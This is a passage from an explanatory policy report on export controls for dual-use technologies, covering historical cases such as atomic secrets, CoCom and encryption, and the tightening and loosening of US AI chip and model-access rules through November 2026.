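Suppliers can cooperate more easily when they can tell whether a buyer is using the technology for war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe classify dual-use technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by integration, which is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Distinguishability depends on the technology's physical features, whether civilian and military versions come from the same production lines, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other.

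The theory concerns arms control agreements, which must reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the states being inspected. Low distinguishability means inspectors need to see more. High integration makes each visit more dangerous, because inspectors checking one weapon would also see unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 modern weapons technologies.

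| | Few uses in the armed forces and economy | Many uses in the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: states can verify limits in several ways | Warships and aircraft: agreements are possible with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: agreements almost always fail |

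The theory was not designed for export controls, but they face related problems. A licensing officer who cannot tell a weather forecaster's computer from a weapon designer's must either approve both purchases or refuse both. If the technology is widely used in the economy, exporters lose many sales when the officer refuses both, which gives them reason to oppose the rule.

### The cost of copying

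A restriction may also last because rivals cannot afford a replacement. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state needs money to buy or build a new weapon, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. An innovation spreads slowly if it requires both a lot of money and major organisational change.

Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's main example. Many countries could obtain the technology, but few learned to operate carriers in war. According to a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most navies instead chose submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten carriers. A rival that cannot copy a weapon may therefore find a cheaper way to counter it.

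Nuclear weapons required a great deal of money but little reorganisation. Even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power, and the cost of making one has fallen as knowledge has spread and more scientists have gained experience. A new weapon can also reduce its inventor's lead, as in Horowitz's account of the dreadnought, the heavily armed battleship that Britain launched in 1906. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet, so Germany, which had less to replace, could begin catching up.

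### Conditions for a lasting restriction

These theories suggest that a restriction should last when there are few suppliers, substitutes are costly, military use is visible, and the suppliers share an interest in refusing to sell.

A restriction is easier to maintain when there are few suppliers, because one defection can be enough to give rivals the technology. If each supplier independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the restriction in any year, the chance that all of them do so for ten years is 36 per cent with two suppliers and below 1 per cent with ten. Real suppliers influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the difficulty grows as suppliers are added.

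The conditions can partly make up for one another. A sole supplier needs nobody's cooperation, and a larger group of suppliers can still work together if they share an enemy. Suppliers that cannot detect military use can still refuse all sales to a country if they accept losing the civilian trade. Cheap substitutes are harder to overcome, because a rival that can make or steal an equivalent does not need the suppliers.

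### Atomic secrets, 1946 to 1958

American, British and Canadian scientists built the atomic bomb together during the Second World War. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue the collaboration after Japan's defeat. Congress did not know about their agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act ended Britain's access by prohibiting officials from giving any foreign country data on atomic weapons or on producing the materials for them.

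The restricted technology had one supplier and an obvious military purpose. But Britain had a substitute in its own scientists. Several had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, including William Penney, who later led the British weapons programme. In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb, and it tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

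The Soviet Union had done so three years earlier. Its first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence. The most damaging leaks came before the 1946 law, which could not take back what others already knew. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts the lesson that the philosopher Toby Ord draws for AI from this failure. He argues that even security as strict as that of Los Alamos would leave rival teams close behind the leader, who would have little time to make a powerful system safe.

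The United States ended its nuclear embargo on Britain after Britain had developed most of the withheld technology itself. In 1957 Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which convinced many Americans that they needed their allies' scientists. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, which at the time meant only Britain, and the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore helped to restore Britain's access, after twelve years in which Britain had paid to rediscover what the United States knew.

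### CoCom and the moving computer threshold

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members, seventeen by the end, included Japan and most of NATO. They drew up lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

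CoCom's members shared an enemy but valued trade with it differently. The United States wanted tighter limits on China than on the Soviet Union, and CoCom adopted them during the Korean War. Britain dropped the extra limits on its own in 1957, and others followed. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union precision milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got an export licence by describing the machines as simpler models. The sales stayed secret until a Japanese trader informed CoCom.

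Computers were harder to control than milling machines because they improved so fast. In the 1960s a handful of mostly American companies made powerful computers, and a large one filled a room. The Soviet bloc copied IBM's System/360 family and introduced its first versions in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals. By the 1980s ordinary offices were buying machines that would have needed close export scrutiny a decade earlier. CoCom freed the simplest personal computers from control in 1984 and relaxed the limits much further in 1990, after communist governments fell across eastern Europe.

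CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 because its members no longer had a common enemy. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's sales. The United States kept its own limits on computer exports, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, American companies needed no individual licence to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, or up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there. In 2002 the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

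Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and colleagues studied export thresholds for computing power for the US government in the 1990s. They explained that a threshold can work only if it is above the power of machines so common that no government can track them, and below the power that important military applications require. The gap between these levels shrank as ordinary processors improved and users learned to link many of them together. A threshold in the wrong place burdens exporters without denying the military user anything important.

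CoCom probably slowed Soviet computing, but it is unclear by how much, because Soviet planners also made poor choices and their factories had trouble producing reliable machines in quantity. CoCom is good evidence that a shared enemy can keep a large group of suppliers cooperating for decades. It also shows that a restriction can remain in law while the goods it covers change almost completely.

### Strong encryption to 2000

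Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, armies and diplomats were its main users, and the United States controlled its export as a weapon. In the 1990s banks, shops and ordinary internet users began to need it too.

The controls focused on key length. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. From 1992, American companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys but struggled to get permission for anything much stronger. The limit kept foreign communications readable to American intelligence, an example of what Farrell and Newman would later call the panopticon effect.

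Weak keys soon became easy to break. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers at several institutions to find a 40-bit Netscape browser key in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one.

Substitutes were already spreading. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies reached the internet and other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters later published the program's source code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805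 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

American software companies complained that the encryption export rules gave business to foreign competitors, and civil liberties lawyers argued in court that source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a technical review. By then encryption failed three of the conditions for keeping a technology from rivals: it had many suppliers, copying it cost almost nothing, and officials could not distinguish its use by spies from its use by shoppers. Governments also did not fully agree that controls were needed, and Germany announced in 1999 that it would not restrict strong encryption.

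The export limits on strong encryption also hurt the American public. Many companies preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere, so some domestic customers got the weak one. Servers still accepted the old export-grade keys long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using them.

### Patent secrecy in wartime

A government can also try to stop inventors from sharing what they know. A 1940 law let the US Patent Office place secrecy orders on inventions whose publication might harm national defence. The inventor could not describe the invention to others or seek a patent abroad, and the office would not grant an American patent while the order lasted. During the Second World War, the office issued orders on about 11,000 applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted most of the orders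 at once when the war ended.

The economist Daniel Gross has used these secrecy orders to study how secrecy affects innovation. He compared secret inventions with others from the same fields and years, and measured how often later patents built on each. He also followed companies' patenting over time to see whether those with many inventions under the orders moved to different fields.

Gross found that secrecy kept the inventions out of public view, as the government had intended, but also made them harder to commercialise and reduced and delayed later work that built on them. Companies affected by the orders shifted their patenting away from the restricted fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after most orders had ended.

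Officials chose the inventions they thought most sensitive, so these may have differed from other patents in ways the comparison could not account for. The study is also better evidence of the harm to American invention than of the benefit in war, because we cannot tell from patent records how much Germany or Japan would have gained from publication. The policy was more likely to succeed than the encryption controls, because the inventor may be the only supplier of a new invention and the Patent Office needed to keep it secret only until the war ended.

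### Chips, weights and hosted models

AI chips, model weights and hosted models meet the four conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | AI chips | Model weights | Hosted frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Strongly met: one firm fabricates nearly all leading chips | Met only until a copy escapes | Met: a few developers run their own servers |
| Costly substitutes | Met for now, especially in manufacturing | Training a new model is costly, copying one is cheap | Partly met: open-weight models do some of the same work |
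| Visible military use | Data centres are visible, their purpose mostly is not | Not met | Partly met: providers can monitor requests |
| Shared interest among suppliers | Partly met: allied firms lose sales to China | Not met between American and Chinese developers | Not met between American and Chinese developers |

Among AI technologies, suppliers have the best chance of keeping advanced chips from rivals. As with the most powerful computers of the 1960s, few companies can make them, and a chip factory is much harder to copy than a processor design. The United States can refuse to sell China any chip above a given performance, so it does not need to know how each chip is used. But this denies the chips to Chinese hospitals and software companies as well as to the Chinese armed forces. Foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, also lose sales, and the United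 States had to persuade the Dutch government to cooperate. Limiting China's access therefore depends on continued agreement between the United States and the Netherlands, much as CoCom depended on agreement between the United States and Britain.

A chip threshold has to move for the reason Goodman and Wolcott gave, though it may not have to move as quickly as one for supercomputers. Office computers soon became as powerful as older supercomputers, but few consumers buy anything like a data centre. The two cases would be more alike if training methods improved so much that modest clusters could produce militarily important models.

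Model weights are more like encryption software and atomic secrets, because after one leak or release, anyone who has them can pass them on. But advanced models need far more compute than the encryption program PGP, which ran easily on an ordinary home computer. Controlling chips can therefore limit how many copies of a stolen model a rival can run.

Providers of hosted models can both monitor users and exclude them, the two effects Farrell and Newman describe. Anthropic detected the Chinese state group's hacking campaign in 2025 because the attackers were using its servers. The licensing directive of June 2026 also suggests that the US government has found a legal instrument for cutting foreigners off from AI models, of the kind Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet. The two effects conflict when users have alternatives, because no provider can monitor attackers who lose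 a hosted account and download an open-weight model.

How good that alternative is depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American government evaluation of July 2026 compared leading closed models with Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had announced that month. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. It never managed to run programs of its choice on the target machine, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step test on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

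Kimi K3 is therefore a partial substitute. A rival that was denied an American model would lose the most on the hardest attacks and less on routine ones. The assessment tested only cyber skills, so it provides little evidence about planning or intelligence analysis, and its exploit score comes from a single set of tasks.

On Vaynman and Volpe's dimensions, general-purpose AI belongs with drones and cyber weapons, for which agreements usually fail. The same model can summarise contracts and military reports, and inspectors in a data centre might see both commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a project would be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so states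 could verify a promise not to pursue one.

This seems plausible for a secret state project on its own site. It is less plausible if superintelligence emerges from the commercial race, because companies would also train civilian products on the same clusters. Inspectors could confirm that a very large training run was under way, but would find it much harder to tell how capable the model would be.

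### Is AI like the bomb?

Proposals to control AI often borrow from nuclear policy, and some call for a non-proliferation regime based on chips. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and collected the main objections to the comparison. AI has uses across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. AI software is also hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nobody knows how fast it will progress.

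The breadth of AI's uses is probably the most serious of these difficulties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries civilian reactors in exchange for giving up weapons because inspectors had a reasonable chance of catching a country that diverted nuclear material. An equivalent bargain for AI would offer civilian chips or models that a country's armed forces could begin using the next day. Supporters of the analogy reply that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical, scarce and hard to make. This supports limiting how much compute a country can obtain, but it does not help anyone check how the country uses it.

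AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that export controls could be worthwhile even if they only keep a rival behind. Even a crude nuclear weapon can deter an invasion, so a non-proliferation policy has largely failed once a rival has one. But an AI model that is a year behind may be much less useful against an opponent with a newer model, particularly in cyber operations. If older models become good enough for most military purposes, delaying a rival will matter less and the nuclear comparison will fit better.

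Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that we can also learn from failed nuclear policies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and preferred to stop the weapons from spreading further. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, infer that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would be.

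Coe and Vaynman's theory leads to a similar expectation. The two nuclear superpowers could collude because both already had nuclear weapons and wanted to deny them to others. The United States is trying to deny advanced chips to China itself, so China gains little by helping to enforce the restriction and a good deal by offering other countries an alternative. American and Chinese interests would be closer if both countries came to fear the same third parties, such as terrorists with a model that could help them build a biological weapon. Both might then support restrictions on the most dangerous models, even while their dispute over chips continued.

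## How have US controls on AI chips tightened and loosened?

The United States began denying China advanced AI chips in October 2022. It extended the controls to more chips and countries until January 2025, relaxed several of them later that year, and tightened them again in November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on dual-use items, issues the rules. Its main reason has been military from the start. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

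### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

A chip control needs a number that separates the chips worth restricting from ordinary ones. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates from the manufacturer's own performance claims. The basic step in running a neural network is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits in each number).

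An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, but each number has twice as many bits, so its TPP is the same. TPP does not measure a chip's memory or its links to other chips.

Under the October 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower links, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

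BIS closed this gap a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the October 2023 rule replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of link speed, as did some less powerful chips with high performance density. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, including much of the Middle East, because it believed that Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries.

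Nvidia redesigned its product again, producing the H20. The chip's TPP was about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the rule would have covered a chip of its density. Its fast memory made it better at running models than expected from its TPP.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts and which China had been buying from abroad. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the aims as to delay China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. The second aim rests on the assumption that China would try to replace American chips anyway, so it is hard to reconcile with later arguments for keeping China dependent on them.

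### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. How easily a buyer could get a licence or an exemption depended on the country.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No individual licence needed |
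| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Singapore | Licences normally granted, up to a cap for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licences normally refused |

A customer outside the embargoed countries could still buy up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

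According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS said it wanted to keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access to American models and large clusters. The rule would have done little for Tier 1 countries, most of which could already buy chips freely. It would mainly have narrowed access for Tier 2 countries, which included members of NATO and the European Union.

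The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The decision came amid protests from industry and partner governments, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tier 2 countries kept the access they would have lost. The older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in force. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US rules, which discouraged foreign customers from buying the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

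The decision also left Chinese companies a way to use chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this included renting out their computing power. Many companies concluded that renting was legal, and data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia to meet the demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

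### Agreements to export more

The administration also began to treat the spread of American chips as a goal in itself. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American AI systems, including chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The order's stated aim was for the world to build on American technology rather than rivals' technology.

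The Gulf states gained most from this approach. Chip exports to them had required licences since 2023, but in May 2025 the United States agreed to allow chip imports for the planned Abu Dhabi campus. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42, which is building the campus, and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

BIS eased the terms for the United Arab Emirates again in July 2026. Most shipments there still need a licence, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS now presumes it will approve applications, and requires no licence if every recipient is on an approved list. The Emirates can therefore obtain far more chips than in 2023, but the US government still decides which companies receive them.

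### Selling to China again

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that they could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump approved sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the 2023 threshold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

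A trade truce widened China's access again. In late 2025 the United States agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of Chinese critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. BIS had just extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. Swanson (2025) reports in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* that BIS suspended this rule until November 2026.

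The House Foreign Affairs Committee later released licensing data for the first months of the H200 policy. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the HeadTopics news report *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. The figure counts approvals, and the number of H200s that reached China may be much smaller, partly because Beijing also had to agree to the purchases.

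China's government has also restricted purchases of American chips, letting Chinese companies buy fewer than they wanted. In the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were turning H200s away. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch.

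Pressure to tighten the American rules grew during 2026. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held up curbs that Trump had approved three times. In November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was briefly out of office at the time over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent.

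### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a 132-page interim final rule, a type that takes effect before public comment. The rule came into force on 19 November, on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027.

The remote access rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and changes in the military balance.

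**Rented computing power.** A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to chips with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

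An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre with 758 of them exceeds the limit of 12 million. It takes fewer of the newer chips to exceed it, as the National Law Review's calculations show.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
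| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, not to the data centre's total. Suppose a Japanese data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 400 to each of two Chinese companies. Their combined 800 chips come to 12.7 million TPP, so Nvidia would need a licence to send the centre more chips. The operator could not avoid the licence requirement by splitting the 800 chips between two sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

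The limit of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer buy each year without a licence. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the old one limited a year's shipments and the new one limits the total that covered companies can use at any time. A cluster of 758 H100s is far too small to train a frontier model, so the rule also affects Chinese companies that rent chips only to run models for large numbers of users.

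Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also applies if the data centre's customer is an intermediary from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

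**Existing data centres.** Chips already abroad come under the rule if their owner starts using them to serve covered companies above the threshold. Data centres that were doing so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide each application individually but has not said what it will consider or what happens if an application is still pending at the deadline. The only penalty stated in the rule for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions".

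Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will divert chips to China. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the chip licences a Malaysian company would need. The separate limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to American companies' data centres abroad.

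A data centre needs no licence to provide computing power solely for recommender systems (software that ranks, filters or suggests products and content, such as videos on a social media app). The supplier must report the arrangement, and the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

The same chips can do both kinds of work, so the exemption depends on checking what customers run. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that one operator runs the two largest sites in Johor, the main Malaysian hub. The operator gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a short-video company. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops advanced AI models. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of the computing power the rule was meant to cut off could remain available.

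Chinese companies without enough domestic manufacturing can have foreign factories make chips to their own designs. The rule narrows how a factory can show that such a chip is not controlled. It also requires licences when the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, which affects some US partners too. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so their shipments face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

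The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, caps and controls on model weights. This changes little in practice because BIS had not enforced them.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that Congress has not passed a bill, supported by BIS, that would give the agency authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule has always covered chips whose main remote user is a Chinese company, and urges companies that violated it to report themselves.

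Chinese companies can still rent American chips in data centres inside the United States, because the rule covers exports and transfers abroad. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Until it does, a Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia might rent the same chips in Virginia, where American authorities can monitor its use more closely.

### After the meeting in Shenzhen

The rule took effect on the day Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting produced no announced change to the rule. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned chips. In an interview that week, Trump suggested the United States might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

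China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), and it criticised the rule again on 1 December. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. The US could still use the rule as leverage in trade talks, because BIS can grant licences generously without changing the text.

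Companies reacted before BIS had decided any cases. Nvidia stopped delivering advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though it was unclear for how long, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026). ChinaTalk cites another Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Baidu. In the short term, access has narrowed more than the rule requires, and Southeast Asian customers with no Chinese connection have lost supplies.

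### Deny chips or sell them?

These reversals reflect two competing strategies. Supporters of denial want to keep China's AI developers short of computing power for as long as possible. Supporters of dependence, including Huang, want Chinese companies to keep buying American chips so that China has less reason to learn to make its own. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* describes the supporters of denial as China hawks in Congress and parts of the administration, and the supporters of dependence as business figures close to Trump.

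The case for denying China advanced AI chips starts from how few it can make itself. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which they would have had little reason to do if they had a good domestic substitute. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

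ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, the new rule would delay China by a little more than a month for every ten percentage points of rented compute it stops. Stopping half would mean a delay of somewhat over five months. Delay here means the extra time Chinese companies would need to reach a given amount of computing power in large clusters. Rented chips supply roughly a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models.

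ChinaTalk favours the rule and calls its estimates of China's compute illustrative. The largest uncertainty is how much of the rented compute BIS will stop, which accounts for about half of the spread in the results. A delay in computing power does not necessarily delay capability by the same amount, since Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal their weights, though they would still need chips to run what they had copied.

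Supporters of keeping China dependent on US chips argue that restricting sales gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise win. When ByteDance and Alibaba can't get the best foreign chips, they have to buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but Nvidia did lose sales. Restrictions can also push the Chinese government to seek domestic suppliers, as the 2018 US ban on sales to ZTE appears to have done.

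Denying China access to chips also invites retaliation. China can withhold the rare earths that American manufacturers need, and that threat already won it some relief from technology controls in the 2025 truce.

There is less evidence that selling chips would slow China's own industry. China set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States was willing to sell it. If Beijing reserves part of the market for Huawei whatever Washington does, American sales add to China's computing power without removing its incentive to replace American chips. The best counterargument is that Beijing has let companies buy some Nvidia chips because Chinese developers need them, and that each purchase keeps those developers using Nvidia's software.

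China's dependence on US chips would also give the United States less leverage if it sold the chips than if it rented them out, because a buyer keeps its chips after a ban. On this reasoning, the policy of early 2026 was poorly designed even for keeping China dependent. BIS approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips that the United States could not take back, then restricted rented computing power, which it could have cut off in a crisis.

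The choice between the strategies depends partly on when an advantage would matter most. A delay of several months could be valuable if AI is improving quickly and a military crisis is possible within a few years. If the contest lasts for decades, it would matter more whether the controls helped China build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers. Frequent policy changes may neither delay China nor keep it dependent on those suppliers, since Chinese companies get many of the chips while Beijing learns not to rely on them.

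## How did access controls reach running AI models?

The United States first tried to control AI models themselves in January 2025, as part of the Diffusion Rule. BIS created a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, for model weights. Exporters use ECCNs to work out whether they need a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further by restricting the use of two Anthropic models whose weights stayed on the company's servers.

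### A licence for model weights

Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the entry applied to closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. A cluster of 30,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, would take just over three months to perform that many. The control applied worldwide, according to JD Supra, and under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* it also covered some weights produced in foreign facilities.

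BIS excluded published weights from the entry. An American developer would have needed a licence to give an Indian company a copy of a closed model, but could have posted the same weights online without one, and the Chinese armed forces could then have downloaded them. The entry also did not cover ordinary hosted access, because users never receive the weights.

BIS never enforced the control on weights, because the administration decided in May 2025 not to apply the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. After a ruling by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the rule was still in effect and that the government had five years to bring a case. BIS formally removed the controls on weights in November 2026. So during the June 2026 dispute, the United States had an unenforced written control on weights and none on the use of hosted models.

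### Developers choose their own users

Developers had been restricting their own releases for years. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared that people would use such systems for disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. By 2026 the main worry was hacking.

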